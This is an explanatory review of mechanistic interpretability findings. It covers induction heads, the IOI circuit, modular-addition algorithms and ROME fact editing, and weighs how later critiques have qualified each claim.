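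Olsson and colleagues intervened to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or only appear alongside it. They changed the architecture so that a single layer could combine information about a token with information about the one before it. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. They also removed heads from trained models and found that, in small models with only attention layers, nearly all in-context learning depended on induction heads.

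They had no such removals for their full-scale models, and they graded their evidence accordingly. (MLPs are the layers in an ordinary transformer that process each token separately.)

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

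Olsson and colleagues were open about how their claim about large models might be wrong. The sudden change might be the point at which a model first learns to combine heads across layers, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time. Even if the score stays steady after that point, the mechanism responsible for it could change.

Olsson and colleagues did offer some direct evidence from a large model, with 13 billion parameters. They found heads that passed the random-token test and also performed more abstract tasks. One helped to translate between English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same kind of pairing. These examples make it more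 plausible that most in-context learning depends on such heads, but the team calls them anecdotal, and a few heads aren't enough to establish the claim.

### The simple story recovers 35% of the effect

The two-step account turned out to be incomplete even in a tiny model. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a strict test in which researchers replace everything an explanation treats as irrelevant. Many beginners never run this test.

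The companion post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies this to a two-layer, attention-only model with eight heads in each layer. The experimenters chose tokens after which induction tends to be useful. On this text the model's loss was 0.160. When they fed the two induction heads unrelated text, the loss rose by 0.053 to 0.213. They then tested how much of this 0.053 each version of the explanation could recover.

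The simple account claims that an induction head copies information only from the token it attends to, searches using only the current token, and matches only against information from the head that looks one token back. Testing these three claims separately recovered 90%, 51% and 79% of the difference, respectively, but testing them together recovered only 35%.

The experimenters then made the explanation less simple, one step at a time:

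| What the explanation allows | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The simple account | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Also matching on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Also first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the current token | 86% |

The post's introduction gives 89% for the final version, but the last experiment it describes gives 86%. The third row makes sense in the Dursley example because a match on "D" and "urs" together is better evidence that "ley" comes next than a match on "urs" alone.

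These percentages show that the diagram most people learn leaves out much of how the heads search for an earlier match. They are still consistent with induction, since every version in the table describes such a search. The percentages aren't strict shares, and they come from one small model.

Some of the researchers who wrote the induction heads paper guessed the 35% figure roughly right before hearing it, and the paper mentions heads that match on more than one token. So they already knew that the diagram was a simplification, but a student who had seen only the diagram would have had no reason to suspect it.

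### A counterexample in four strings

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, wrote in a comment on Nanda's 2024 reading list that many people take the induction head hypothesis to be "much stronger than evidence supports", and that a mathematical claim in *A Mathematical Framework* is wrong.

Elhage and colleagues argue that a transformer with a single attention layer amounts to a table of bigrams (which token tends to follow which) plus several tables of "skip-trigrams". A skip-trigram is a rule of the form A ... B → C. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", then "mind" becomes more likely as the next token. They write that one can "simply read off" these rules from the weights, and that for one-layer models there is "no longer any algorithmic mystery".

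Shlegeris's counterexample is a language with only four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the last letter from the first three. The current token is always Q, so each skip-trigram can only add a fixed vote for T or F when it finds a particular earlier letter. Write a, b, c and d for the votes towards T from the letters A, B, C and D, with negative numbers favouring F. To get all four strings right, the votes must satisfy

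a + c > 0, b + d > 0, a + d < 0, b + c < 0.

Adding the first two inequalities gives a + b + c + d > 0. Adding the last two gives a + b + c + d < 0. No set of votes can satisfy both, and a bigram rule for Q doesn't help because it adds the same amount in all four cases.

A one-layer transformer with two heads can solve the task because each head's attention weights add up to one, so attending strongly to one token leaves little attention for the rest. When B is present, the first head attends to it and adds nothing to the output. When B is absent, the head attends to C or D, pushing the output toward T for C and F for D. The second head does the reverse. It adds nothing when A is present, and otherwise pushes the output toward F for C and T for D. Each head therefore has no effect in the cases the other handles, which no list of independent skip-trigrams can describe.

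Elhage and colleagues do mention the cause in a footnote, where they note that attention to one token technically depends on all the others. They also qualify their claim to "fully understand" one-layer models, comparing that understanding to what one gets from looking at the weights of a giant linear regression. One of the paper's authors replied to Shlegeris that they had always thought of skip-trigrams as competing for attention, but hadn't realised that the competition could produce this behaviour. So the objection is correct if one reads the claim as an exact equivalence. Shlegeris doesn't claim to know whether it matters much for one-layer models trained on real text.

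Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, called the comment on the reading list a "fair point" and agreed to add it. Nanda still recommended the paper highly because it teaches people how to think about the parts of a transformer. Nanda gave the idealised induction head as an example of an algorithm that attention can carry out, even if real heads don't follow it exactly. Shlegeris agreed that the idealised version is worth thinking through, but said readers should know it "isn't much of what those heads are actually doing".

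"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" breaks a transformer into additive parts, and a great deal of later work builds on that approach without depending on the paper's skip-trigram claim about one-layer models. Readers who are told to disregard that claim can still learn the framework from the paper.

### Other heads matter more for learning from examples

Shlegeris's complaint about the induction head hypothesis got stronger support from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025). The paper compared induction heads with another kind of attention head, function vector (FV) heads, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

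Yin and Steinhardt used the more common meaning of in-context learning, few-shot learning. The prompt gives a model ten examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and then a new word to answer. A function vector (FV) head carries a compact representation of the task. To find such heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then inserted a head's average activation from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. If it rose from 0.10 to 0.25, the head scored 0.15.

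Next, Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads of each kind and measured how much few-shot accuracy fell. At first, disabling induction heads hurt accuracy more than disabling random heads did, as earlier studies had found. But in most of the models, the top FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the reverse was also true. So they repeated the experiment, this time disabling induction heads only if they weren't also among the top 2% of FV heads, and vice versa.

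In models with more than a billion parameters, removing these purer induction heads did about as little harm as removing heads at random, but removing the purer FV heads still did a lot of damage. The two kinds mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap widened as models got larger. Earlier researchers had concentrated on small models, where the gap would have been hard to see.

Most of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes from the two definitions. When Yin and Steinhardt switched to the older measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, the result reversed in models above 345 million parameters. Removing induction heads now did more harm than removing FV heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Olsson and colleagues had explained in 2022 that most people had few-shot learning in mind and that they were measuring something else.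 Anyone who repeated their conclusion without the definition was therefore likely to mislead readers.

The new result has its own weakness, because it compares heads chosen by different criteria. Yin and Steinhardt chose FV heads by their effect on few-shot prompts, but chose induction heads by where they attend in random text. That makes it less surprising that removing FV heads harms few-shot learning. They reduced the problem by testing on tasks they hadn't used to choose the heads, and the contrast in larger models is probably too big for the selection method to explain all of it.

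Induction heads may also matter during training even if a finished model doesn't need them. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. FV heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of them had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw an FV head become an induction head. They suggest that models learn induction first and build the more complex FV mechanism on top of it. They leave it to others to test this by stopping induction heads from forming and seeing whether FV heads still develop.

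The older wording is still in use. Later that year, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) introduced induction heads as "particularly important for in-context learning". This is defensible in context because the abstract is about two-layer transformers, where the original evidence is strongest, but a reader who remembers only the phrase will probably apply it to large models like ChatGPT.

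On current evidence, it's safe to teach that transformers with at least two layers develop induction heads, and that in small attention-only models these heads account for most of the improvement in prediction from early to late tokens. But it is no longer reasonable to teach that induction heads are the main reason large models can learn a task from a few examples.

### The indirect object circuit

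In the 2022 IOI paper, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". They traced this to a circuit of attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, and others pass this information to later "name mover" heads, which then attend less to "John" and copy the remaining name to the output.

The claim was about one model and one kind of sentence, but the paper became the standard example of a circuit in a language model. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, call the task "a canonical benchmark" and cite more than a dozen papers that use it. Whether the result holds up therefore matters beyond GPT-2 small, because researchers often test new circuit-finding methods by checking whether they find this circuit.

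Researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well the circuit alone reproduces the whole model's output. To measure this, they keep the activations inside the circuit and replace the signals coming from everywhere else. The replacement can be a value from a different prompt (resampling), an average over many prompts (mean ablation), or zero (zero ablation).

They also need a way to compare the outputs. One option is the logit difference, which measures how strongly the model favours "Mary" over "John". Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities *p* and the circuit's probabilities *q*,

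D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q),

which is zero when the two match and grows as they move apart. If the model gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, and the circuit gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.04.

Joseph Miller and two colleagues warned in 2024 that faithfulness scores are sensitive to small differences in how researchers carry out the ablation, so a score depends partly on the method. The same circuit in the same model can look nearly complete under one method and much worse under another.

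### Which of two circuits is better?

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such choices lead researchers to prefer the wrong circuit. They took published circuits, including the one for IOI, and made altered versions of the same size by swapping some connections for others. They calculated a faithfulness score for each circuit from KL divergence and tested its answers on separate prompts, usually by counting how often they matched the full model's. Then they counted the pairs in which the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on this test.

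| Pairs in which the score preferred the worse circuit | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, published circuit against an altered one | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| IOI, two altered circuits | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Comparing years, published against altered | 1.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |
| Comparing years, two altered circuits | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |

The lower rows come from a task in which GPT-2 has to complete a range of years with an end year later than the start year. Geng and colleagues counted how often a circuit gave a later year, whether or not the full model gave the same one. Zero ablation did well at comparing the published IOI circuit with altered ones, but did worse than chance on the years task. So always avoiding one particular method won't solve the problem, though resampling did best overall.

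Geng and colleagues blame the replacement itself. The remaining parts of the circuit receive inputs they would never get in the intact model, and a circuit can score well because it happens to work on those unusual inputs. They selected 100 cases where the worse circuit kept scoring higher and restored some of the original signals. The better circuit then scored higher in 96 of them.

The rates in the table may overstate the problem a little. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 52% and "John" 48%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% is very close in KL divergence but gets the answer wrong, while one that gives "Mary" 90% gets the answer right but has a much worse divergence. The second circuit isn't obviously the better description of the model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can disagree. They also used resampling to decide which circuit was really better, which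 gives resampling an advantage in the comparison. But on the task with years, the circuits that zero ablation wrongly ranked higher gave a later year about 26 percentage points less often than the better ones, a gap too large for near ties to explain.

In the same experiments, the original IOI circuit gave the same answer as GPT-2 small 99% of the time. This is good evidence that the circuit can do the task on prompts of this type, at least when resampled activations replace the activations in the rest of the model. It isn't evidence that the circuit does better than every other circuit of the same size, and some of the altered circuits came close to matching it.

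### One task, more than one circuit

Franco and colleagues found that the IOI circuit is also something of an average across prompts. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt, starting from where each attention head attends and working backwards to the earlier signals that made it attend there. They varied the order of the names and used 15 different wordings.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for prompts that name the recipient first ("Mary and John ... John gave") and one for prompts that name the recipient second ("John and Mary ... John gave"). The wording made little difference, but in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the wording mattered instead.

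Both groups in GPT-2 small use many of the same heads, including a well-known name mover, which receives different information in each. When the recipient comes second, several earlier heads mark that name as the second item in a pair, and the name mover uses this mark. When the recipient comes first, the mark would point to the wrong person, and the model relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure. Franco and colleagues got these descriptions from a language model and treat them as suggestive. By their test, about 63% of the signals they traced in GPT-2 small had a description that worked better than chance. The split between the groups is the firmer result because it doesn't depend on the descriptions.

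Someone who learned the circuit from the 2022 paper would still have a mostly correct list of its parts, but would be wrong to think that the parts always work together in the same way.

### Circuits that aren't specific to their task

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour without revealing much about it. If the same components appear in the circuit for every task, they may be doing something general that the model always needs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two automated methods to find circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, in five newer models with two to four billion parameters. They tested whether each circuit was consistent, meaning that the same components recur from one example to the next, and specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than others.

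Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across a task's examples but hardly specific to the task. With one of the methods, components that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up 89% of the circuit for any single example. With the same method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The gap was 5.4 points with the other method.

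Circuits made of individual neurons had the opposite problem. Removing them did far more harm to their own task, by 27 to 29 points, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit belonged to the shared set. IOI was an exception even here, since removing its neuron circuit didn't change accuracy.

The circuits depended more on the method used to find them than on the task. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits found with the two methods for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while circuits found with one of the methods for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If each circuit had 50 components, the first pair would share about 19 and the second about 36.

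Jack Merullo and colleagues had earlier found that the IOI circuit in a larger version of GPT-2 shared 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. They took this as a sign that the model reuses an algorithm, and they may be right, as the two tasks have a similar structure. But Li and Subramani, who cite this work, found heavy overlap between unrelated tasks too, such as addition and science questions, so overlap alone is weak evidence of a shared algorithm.

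None of this directly retests the 2022 circuit. Li and Subramani didn't use GPT-2 small, and automated methods often select whole MLP blocks, which are large and probably do many jobs. Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, picked out individual attention heads, and gave each group of heads a role that others could check. Their work supports a detailed account of IOI better than a ranked list of components would. But the newer results do undermine the habit of treating any circuit that passes a faithfulness test as an explanation of how a model does one task.

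The IOI result holds as a description of GPT-2 small on a narrow set of sentences, with the correction that the model handles the two name orders differently. A looser general claim also has some support, since *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* reports name mover heads in Pythia models of several sizes. A larger model may still have a different circuit, and 99% agreement doesn't rule out other correct circuits.

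### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is the simplest case because researchers can write down the algorithm exactly. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this kind of clock arithmetic (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). They concluded that the network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. If *a* and *b* are the angles for the two numbers, the network combines their sines and cosines using identities such as

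cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

It then scores each possible answer *c* using cos(a + b − c), which is highest when *c* is correct. It does this on several circles at once, and the numbers go round each circle at a different speed, so wrong answers that score well on one circle score badly on another.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that similar networks trained on the same problem can learn a different algorithm. They call Nanda's algorithm the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. In the Pizza, the network also starts with numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two being added. On a clock face, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint between 2 and 12 lies in the opposite direction, towards 1. Both pairs add up to 14, which is 2 on a clock, so the network can identify the answer from the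 line through the midpoint and the centre.

A little trigonometry shows how to tell the two apart. The midpoint's horizontal coordinate is

(cos a + cos b)/2 = cos((a − b)/2) cos((a + b)/2),

and the vertical one is the same with a sine in place of the last cosine. The factor cos((a − b)/2) shrinks as the numbers move apart. For 12 and 6, which sit on opposite sides of the clock, the midpoint is the centre itself and carries no information about the sum. A Pizza network therefore has to rely on its other circles for such pairs, whereas the Clock works equally well for every pair.

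Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the architecture or the starting weights could decide which algorithm a network learned, and that some networks ran both in parallel. This is consistent with what Nanda and colleagues found in their own network, where they had tested the algorithm in several ways. But it means we can't assume that other networks add like a clock because this one does, even when the task, training data and general design are the same. The problem had a known answer and the networks were small enough to take apart completely, so there is even less reason to expect a circuit from one language model to carry over unchanged to another.

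In the comments on the 2024 list, a reader asked Nanda whether *The Clock and the Pizza* counted as important work building on the grokking paper. Nanda knew of no problems with the paper and thought it was nice, but didn't consider it important enough to add.

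## What became of the claim that facts can be located and edited?

Researchers who study modular addition can check their account of a network against a known algorithm. They have no such check for how a language model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but in 2022 the ROME paper gave an unusually concrete account. Meng and colleagues traced facts like this to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then changed the weights of one layer so that the model gave a different answer. The forum post *But is it really in Rome* describes a model edited to move the tower to Rome. The edited model generated text placing the tower "right across from St Peter's Basilica in Rome, Italy", so the edit seems to have done more than swap one word for another.

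The demonstration was persuasive partly because it seemed to support three claims at once:

- The recall claim is that certain layers matter when the model recalls a fact.
- The storage claim is that the weights in those layers hold the fact.
- The editing claim is that changing those weights changes what the model knows.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the layers that matter. They added noise to "Eiffel Tower" and then restored one internal state at a time to see how far the probability of "Paris" recovered. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the state at layer 15 for the last token of the subject (here "Tower") recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLP layers contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

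From this they proposed that the middle MLP layers look up what the model knows about a subject when it reaches the end of the name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence. To test the idea they developed rank-one model editing, or ROME, which treats part of an MLP layer as a lookup table. When the model reads "Tower", the layer computes a list of numbers, the key *k*. A weight matrix *W* then turns the key into the layer's output, the value *Wk*. An edit has three steps:

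1. To get the key, the researchers run the model on "Eiffel Tower" after each of 50 short random texts and average the layer's activations at the last token.
2. They search for a value *v* that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
3. They change *W* so that the key produces *v*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

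The last step has an exact solution,

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how keys usually vary together. The edit adds the matrix (v − Wk)uᵀ to W. This added matrix has rank one because it is one column multiplied by one row. Since uᵀk = 1, the new matrix W′ gives W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended. For any other key *q*, the output changes by (v − Wk) multiplied by uᵀq, which is small if *q* has little in common with the Eiffel Tower's key, *k*.

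The edits did well on CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of 21,919 false statements. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the false answer was more probable than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. They also asked about similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, such as other landmarks in Paris. There, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

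Edits also generalised best at the middle layers and the last token of the subject, the location Meng and colleagues had found by causal tracing. They took this as a sign that they understood not only "*where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*". But they said that ROME was a research tool for editing one fact at a time, and that an edit works in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change what it says when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark.

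### Edits work at layers where tracing finds little

The evidence that tracing and editing agreed came from averages. Even if most facts traced to layer 6 and most edits worked best there, a fact that traced to layer 18 could still be just as easy to edit at layer 6. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, already got right. Researchers usually edit this model somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but many of the facts traced to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues applied ROME to each fact at nine different layers and scored the edit as

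(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where *p* is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises "Rome" from 2% to 99% scores 0.99.

If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, layers with stronger tracing results should also have higher editing scores. At layer 6 the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

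The difference of 0.1 points is weaker evidence against tracing than it sounds, because average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where the choice of layer explained much less of the variation in scores. Tracing still never added more than 3.2 points. It helped most when they made editing resemble tracing by adding noise to the subject, and even then the choice of layer explained far more.

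The high scores are a problem for the storage claim. If an edit at layer 21 moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome about as well as an edit at layer 6, the success at layer 6 can't show that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Each layer adds to a running total, so a strong change in one can override what several others contributed. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact, which makes some of this less surprising, but the edits also worked well outside the middle layers.

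This does not refute the recall claim. Hase and colleagues think that tracing did reveal something about the last token of the subject, but not where to edit. They object to using an edit as proof of where a fact is stored, which many other interpretability studies had also done.

### What an edited model gets wrong

Whether facts can be edited depends on what counts as changing what a model knows. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a smaller GPT-2 edited to put the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre before "Obama was born in", the edited model completed it with "Rome".

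CounterFact's own test for side effects missed this because its questions about other subjects don't mention the edited one. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues put the edited statement in front of each question. If the edit changed an actress's mother tongue to English, they would state that and then ask about Montesquieu's native language. They counted how often the true answer was still more probable than the one from the edit.

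| Model and editing method | Original questions | With the edited statement in front |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 |

The unedited models also do worse in the right-hand column, probably because they tend to repeat a word that has just appeared. The fair comparison for ROME on GPT-J is therefore between 0.33 and 0.63. The side effect is still large, and it is larger on GPT-2 XL. Constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far any weight can move, has a smaller side effect but works less well when the wording changes.

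Edits can also fail to spread as far as they should. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, edited GPT-2 XL to say that a person with a toothache should see a lawyer. The model still recommended a dentist when asked about "tooth pain". They also edited the model to say that Canada's capital is Rome, but it completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

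The toothache example is the more telling of the two. Rome is the capital of Italy, nobody had edited that fact, and Meng and colleagues had already said edits work in one direction. But someone who believes lawyers treat toothaches would presumably also send a person with tooth pain to one. Niu and colleagues conclude that ROME changes associations between particular words, which don't amount to knowledge. People hold inconsistent beliefs too, so one can dispute how much consistency knowledge requires, but an edit that depends on the choice between "toothache" and "tooth pain" is shallower than the St Peter's example suggests.

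### Neurons for facts and neurons for grammar

Niu and colleagues' main target was the broader knowledge neuron thesis, the idea that models recall facts from MLP weights much as one looks up an entry in a table. Damai Dai and colleagues had taken this idea furthest, arguing that a fact such as Canada's capital depends on two to five neurons. They found these neurons by measuring how strongly each one affects the probability of the answer, and reported that switching them off made the answer less likely.

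Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely, even though the search hadn't included them. The method finds neurons for grammar about as readily as for facts, and in the same upper layers.

This shows that finding a handful of influential neurons isn't special evidence of a store of facts, though the neurons may still have something to do with facts. Their influence was also limited. Switching off the grammar neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect word. In an earlier evaluation that Niu and colleagues cite, editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The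 plural neuron also affected "scattered", which is grammatical with singular nouns but more common with plural ones, so the neuron may track which words occur together rather than a grammatical rule.

Niu and colleagues also repeated causal tracing on sentences about grammar. The separation between an early stage in the MLP layers and a late one in attention disappeared, and it was also missing from many of the traces for facts. The recall claim may therefore describe the average across facts better than it describes individual facts.

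### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer an explanation of how an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't hold the fact. They studied a finer version of activation patching that replaces only the part of an activation along one direction.

Patching can create a route to an answer that the model wasn't using. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*. For the Eiffel Tower *x* is 1 and for the Colosseum it is −1, but later layers ignore *x*. The model would output "Rome" if *y* fell to −1, but *y* is 0 for both landmarks, so the model isn't using either number to tell them apart. Patching from the Colosseum to the Eiffel Tower along the diagonal changes the sum *x* + *y* to −1 and leaves the difference *x* − *y* at 1. The new activation is (0, −1), so the model outputs "Rome".

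Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2 XL that changed its answers about facts. When they removed the part of each direction that later layers ignore, the effect disappeared. Replacing the MLP layer's whole activation had hardly any effect either. They also showed that a ROME edit is often close to an intervention along one such direction. The match was best in layers 20 to 35, slightly later than the layer where Meng and colleagues' edits had generalised best. Removing the ignored part in those layers reduced the intervention's score to below 0.001 on the measure Hase and colleagues used.

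Makelov and colleagues don't count it as a fault in ROME if an edit works by creating a new route through the model, because an edit is supposed to change the model. In their view, the illusion is concluding from a successful edit that the layer had stored the fact. If edits can work through new routes, that would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in almost any layer.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, the method Makelov and colleagues used to find the directions. Wu and colleagues applied the illusion test to a toy network, using a direction that Makelov and colleagues regarded as genuine. The direction lost 80% of its effect, which shows that the test can reject a correct explanation. A direction that later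 layers partly ignore may just reflect how activations vary from one input to another.

Wu and colleagues also criticised Makelov and colleagues' experiments. For the indirect object task, the suspect direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the direction was still important because it removed about 47% of the model's preference for the right name, and a few such components together could change the answer. For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues pointed out that such a direction could simply force the model to give the answer the direction had been trained to produce, and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

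That is a good reason to test such directions on new facts. It affects the comparison with ROME much less, because that part of the work started from ROME's own edits. And if a direction can make the model give one answer without explaining how the model recalls facts, a successful edit to one fact isn't much evidence that the fact is stored there either. Another result supports Makelov and colleagues. They found an effective direction for the indirect object task even after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, so finding one is little evidence of what the layer had learned.

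The exchange was friendlier than the papers' titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues thank Geiger for helping to write parts of their paper, and Wu and colleagues thank Makelov and both coauthors for comments on the reply.

### Where the three claims stand in 2026

Later work has mostly weakened the link between locating facts and editing them. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, a 2024 workshop paper, found that the best possible edits at random places in a model could be as effective as edits at places picked by a localization method. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports that causal tracing located visual knowledge in early versions of Stable Diffusion but not in newer image generators.

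The layer a fact is traced to also depends on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring edits, includes traces for several phrasings of the same fact. "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" led to layer 16, "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" to layer 12, and a sentence calling it the most iconic structure in the city to layer 20. A similar change to a prompt about the Space Needle moved the result from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, but they pose a difficulty for an editor that has to choose one layer, and less of one for the broader claim that recall depends on a range of middle layers.

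*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports more mixed results for models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. In one such model, LLaDA, the layers with the strongest causal traces were also the best to edit (a correlation of 0.98 across layers). In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the traces had faded. Two other methods of finding the important layers agreed with causal tracing in both models, so faulty tracing probably doesn't explain Dream's low correlation. LLaDA's high correlation doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who looked at differences between individual facts.

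It is reasonable to teach that middle MLP layers often matter for recalling a fact, and that ROME can change a model's answer to a question and to many rewordings of it. Neither finding shows that one layer stores the fact. Storage in MLP layers may still be part of the explanation, but nobody has fully explained how it would work. In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, Nanda describes a Google DeepMind project that tried to find out. The team found evidence that models spread facts across overlapping sets of neurons and ruled out some simple explanations, but Nanda writes that the project failed at its main goal because the mechanism "seems cursed and complex".

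### How seven papers cite ROME

If the storage claim had become entrenched, recent papers would repeat it without mentioning the objections. A search of arXiv for papers since June 2025 returned five that discuss ROME. The query mentioned the challenge to causal tracing, so the search was more likely to return papers that acknowledge it. The sorting below uses only each paper's passages on ROME, so a paper could discuss the objections elsewhere.

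Three of the five papers raise the problem. *KnowledgeDebugger* cites Hase and colleagues' result and adds the traces of the Eiffel Tower. The study of diffusion models tests the question directly and chooses where to edit by trying different layers. *COMPKE* (2025), a set of complex questions for testing edited models, notes that causal tracing doesn't always identify the best place to edit.

The other two describe ROME without the objections, though neither says outright that one layer stores a fact. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) calls ROME and its successor strong evidence that local changes can edit "at least some forms of knowledge". This is mainly a qualified version of the claim that facts can be edited. *KLOD* (2026), which proposes a different editing method, says that ROME finds layers important for recall, which is still fair.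 But it also says such methods are designed around "where the target knowledge is localized", which comes closer to assuming that the knowledge is stored there.

A separate search for the ROME paper's title found two 2024 studies that applied the method in new ways. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) used tracing to choose a layer for editing relations, such as "is located in", instead of subjects. It presents successful edits at the traced location as support for the approach, a year after Hase and colleagues released their objection to that inference. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. One of its footnotes cites Hase and colleagues as a further reason to try editing in many places.

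These papers show that some researchers who work on editing know about the objection, and that at least one team used the old argument after the objection was published. They can't show which is more common. Even if the five recent papers were a random sample, three out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and the wording of the search adds to the uncertainty. Settling the question would require a much larger random sample, sorted by which of the three claims each paper relies on.

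Citation counts would be a natural second check, but comparable figures for the original and its critiques don't seem to be available. The website Paper Digest ranked the paper by Meng and colleagues tenth among the most influential from NeurIPS 2022 in its March 2026 edition, but that ranking doesn't show whether the critiques are closing the gap in citations. The paper by Hase and colleagues appeared at the same conference a year later, so one could compare the citations each received in its second year. Even then, many people cite ROME to compare a new editing method with it, which they can do without believing that it shows where a model stores its facts.

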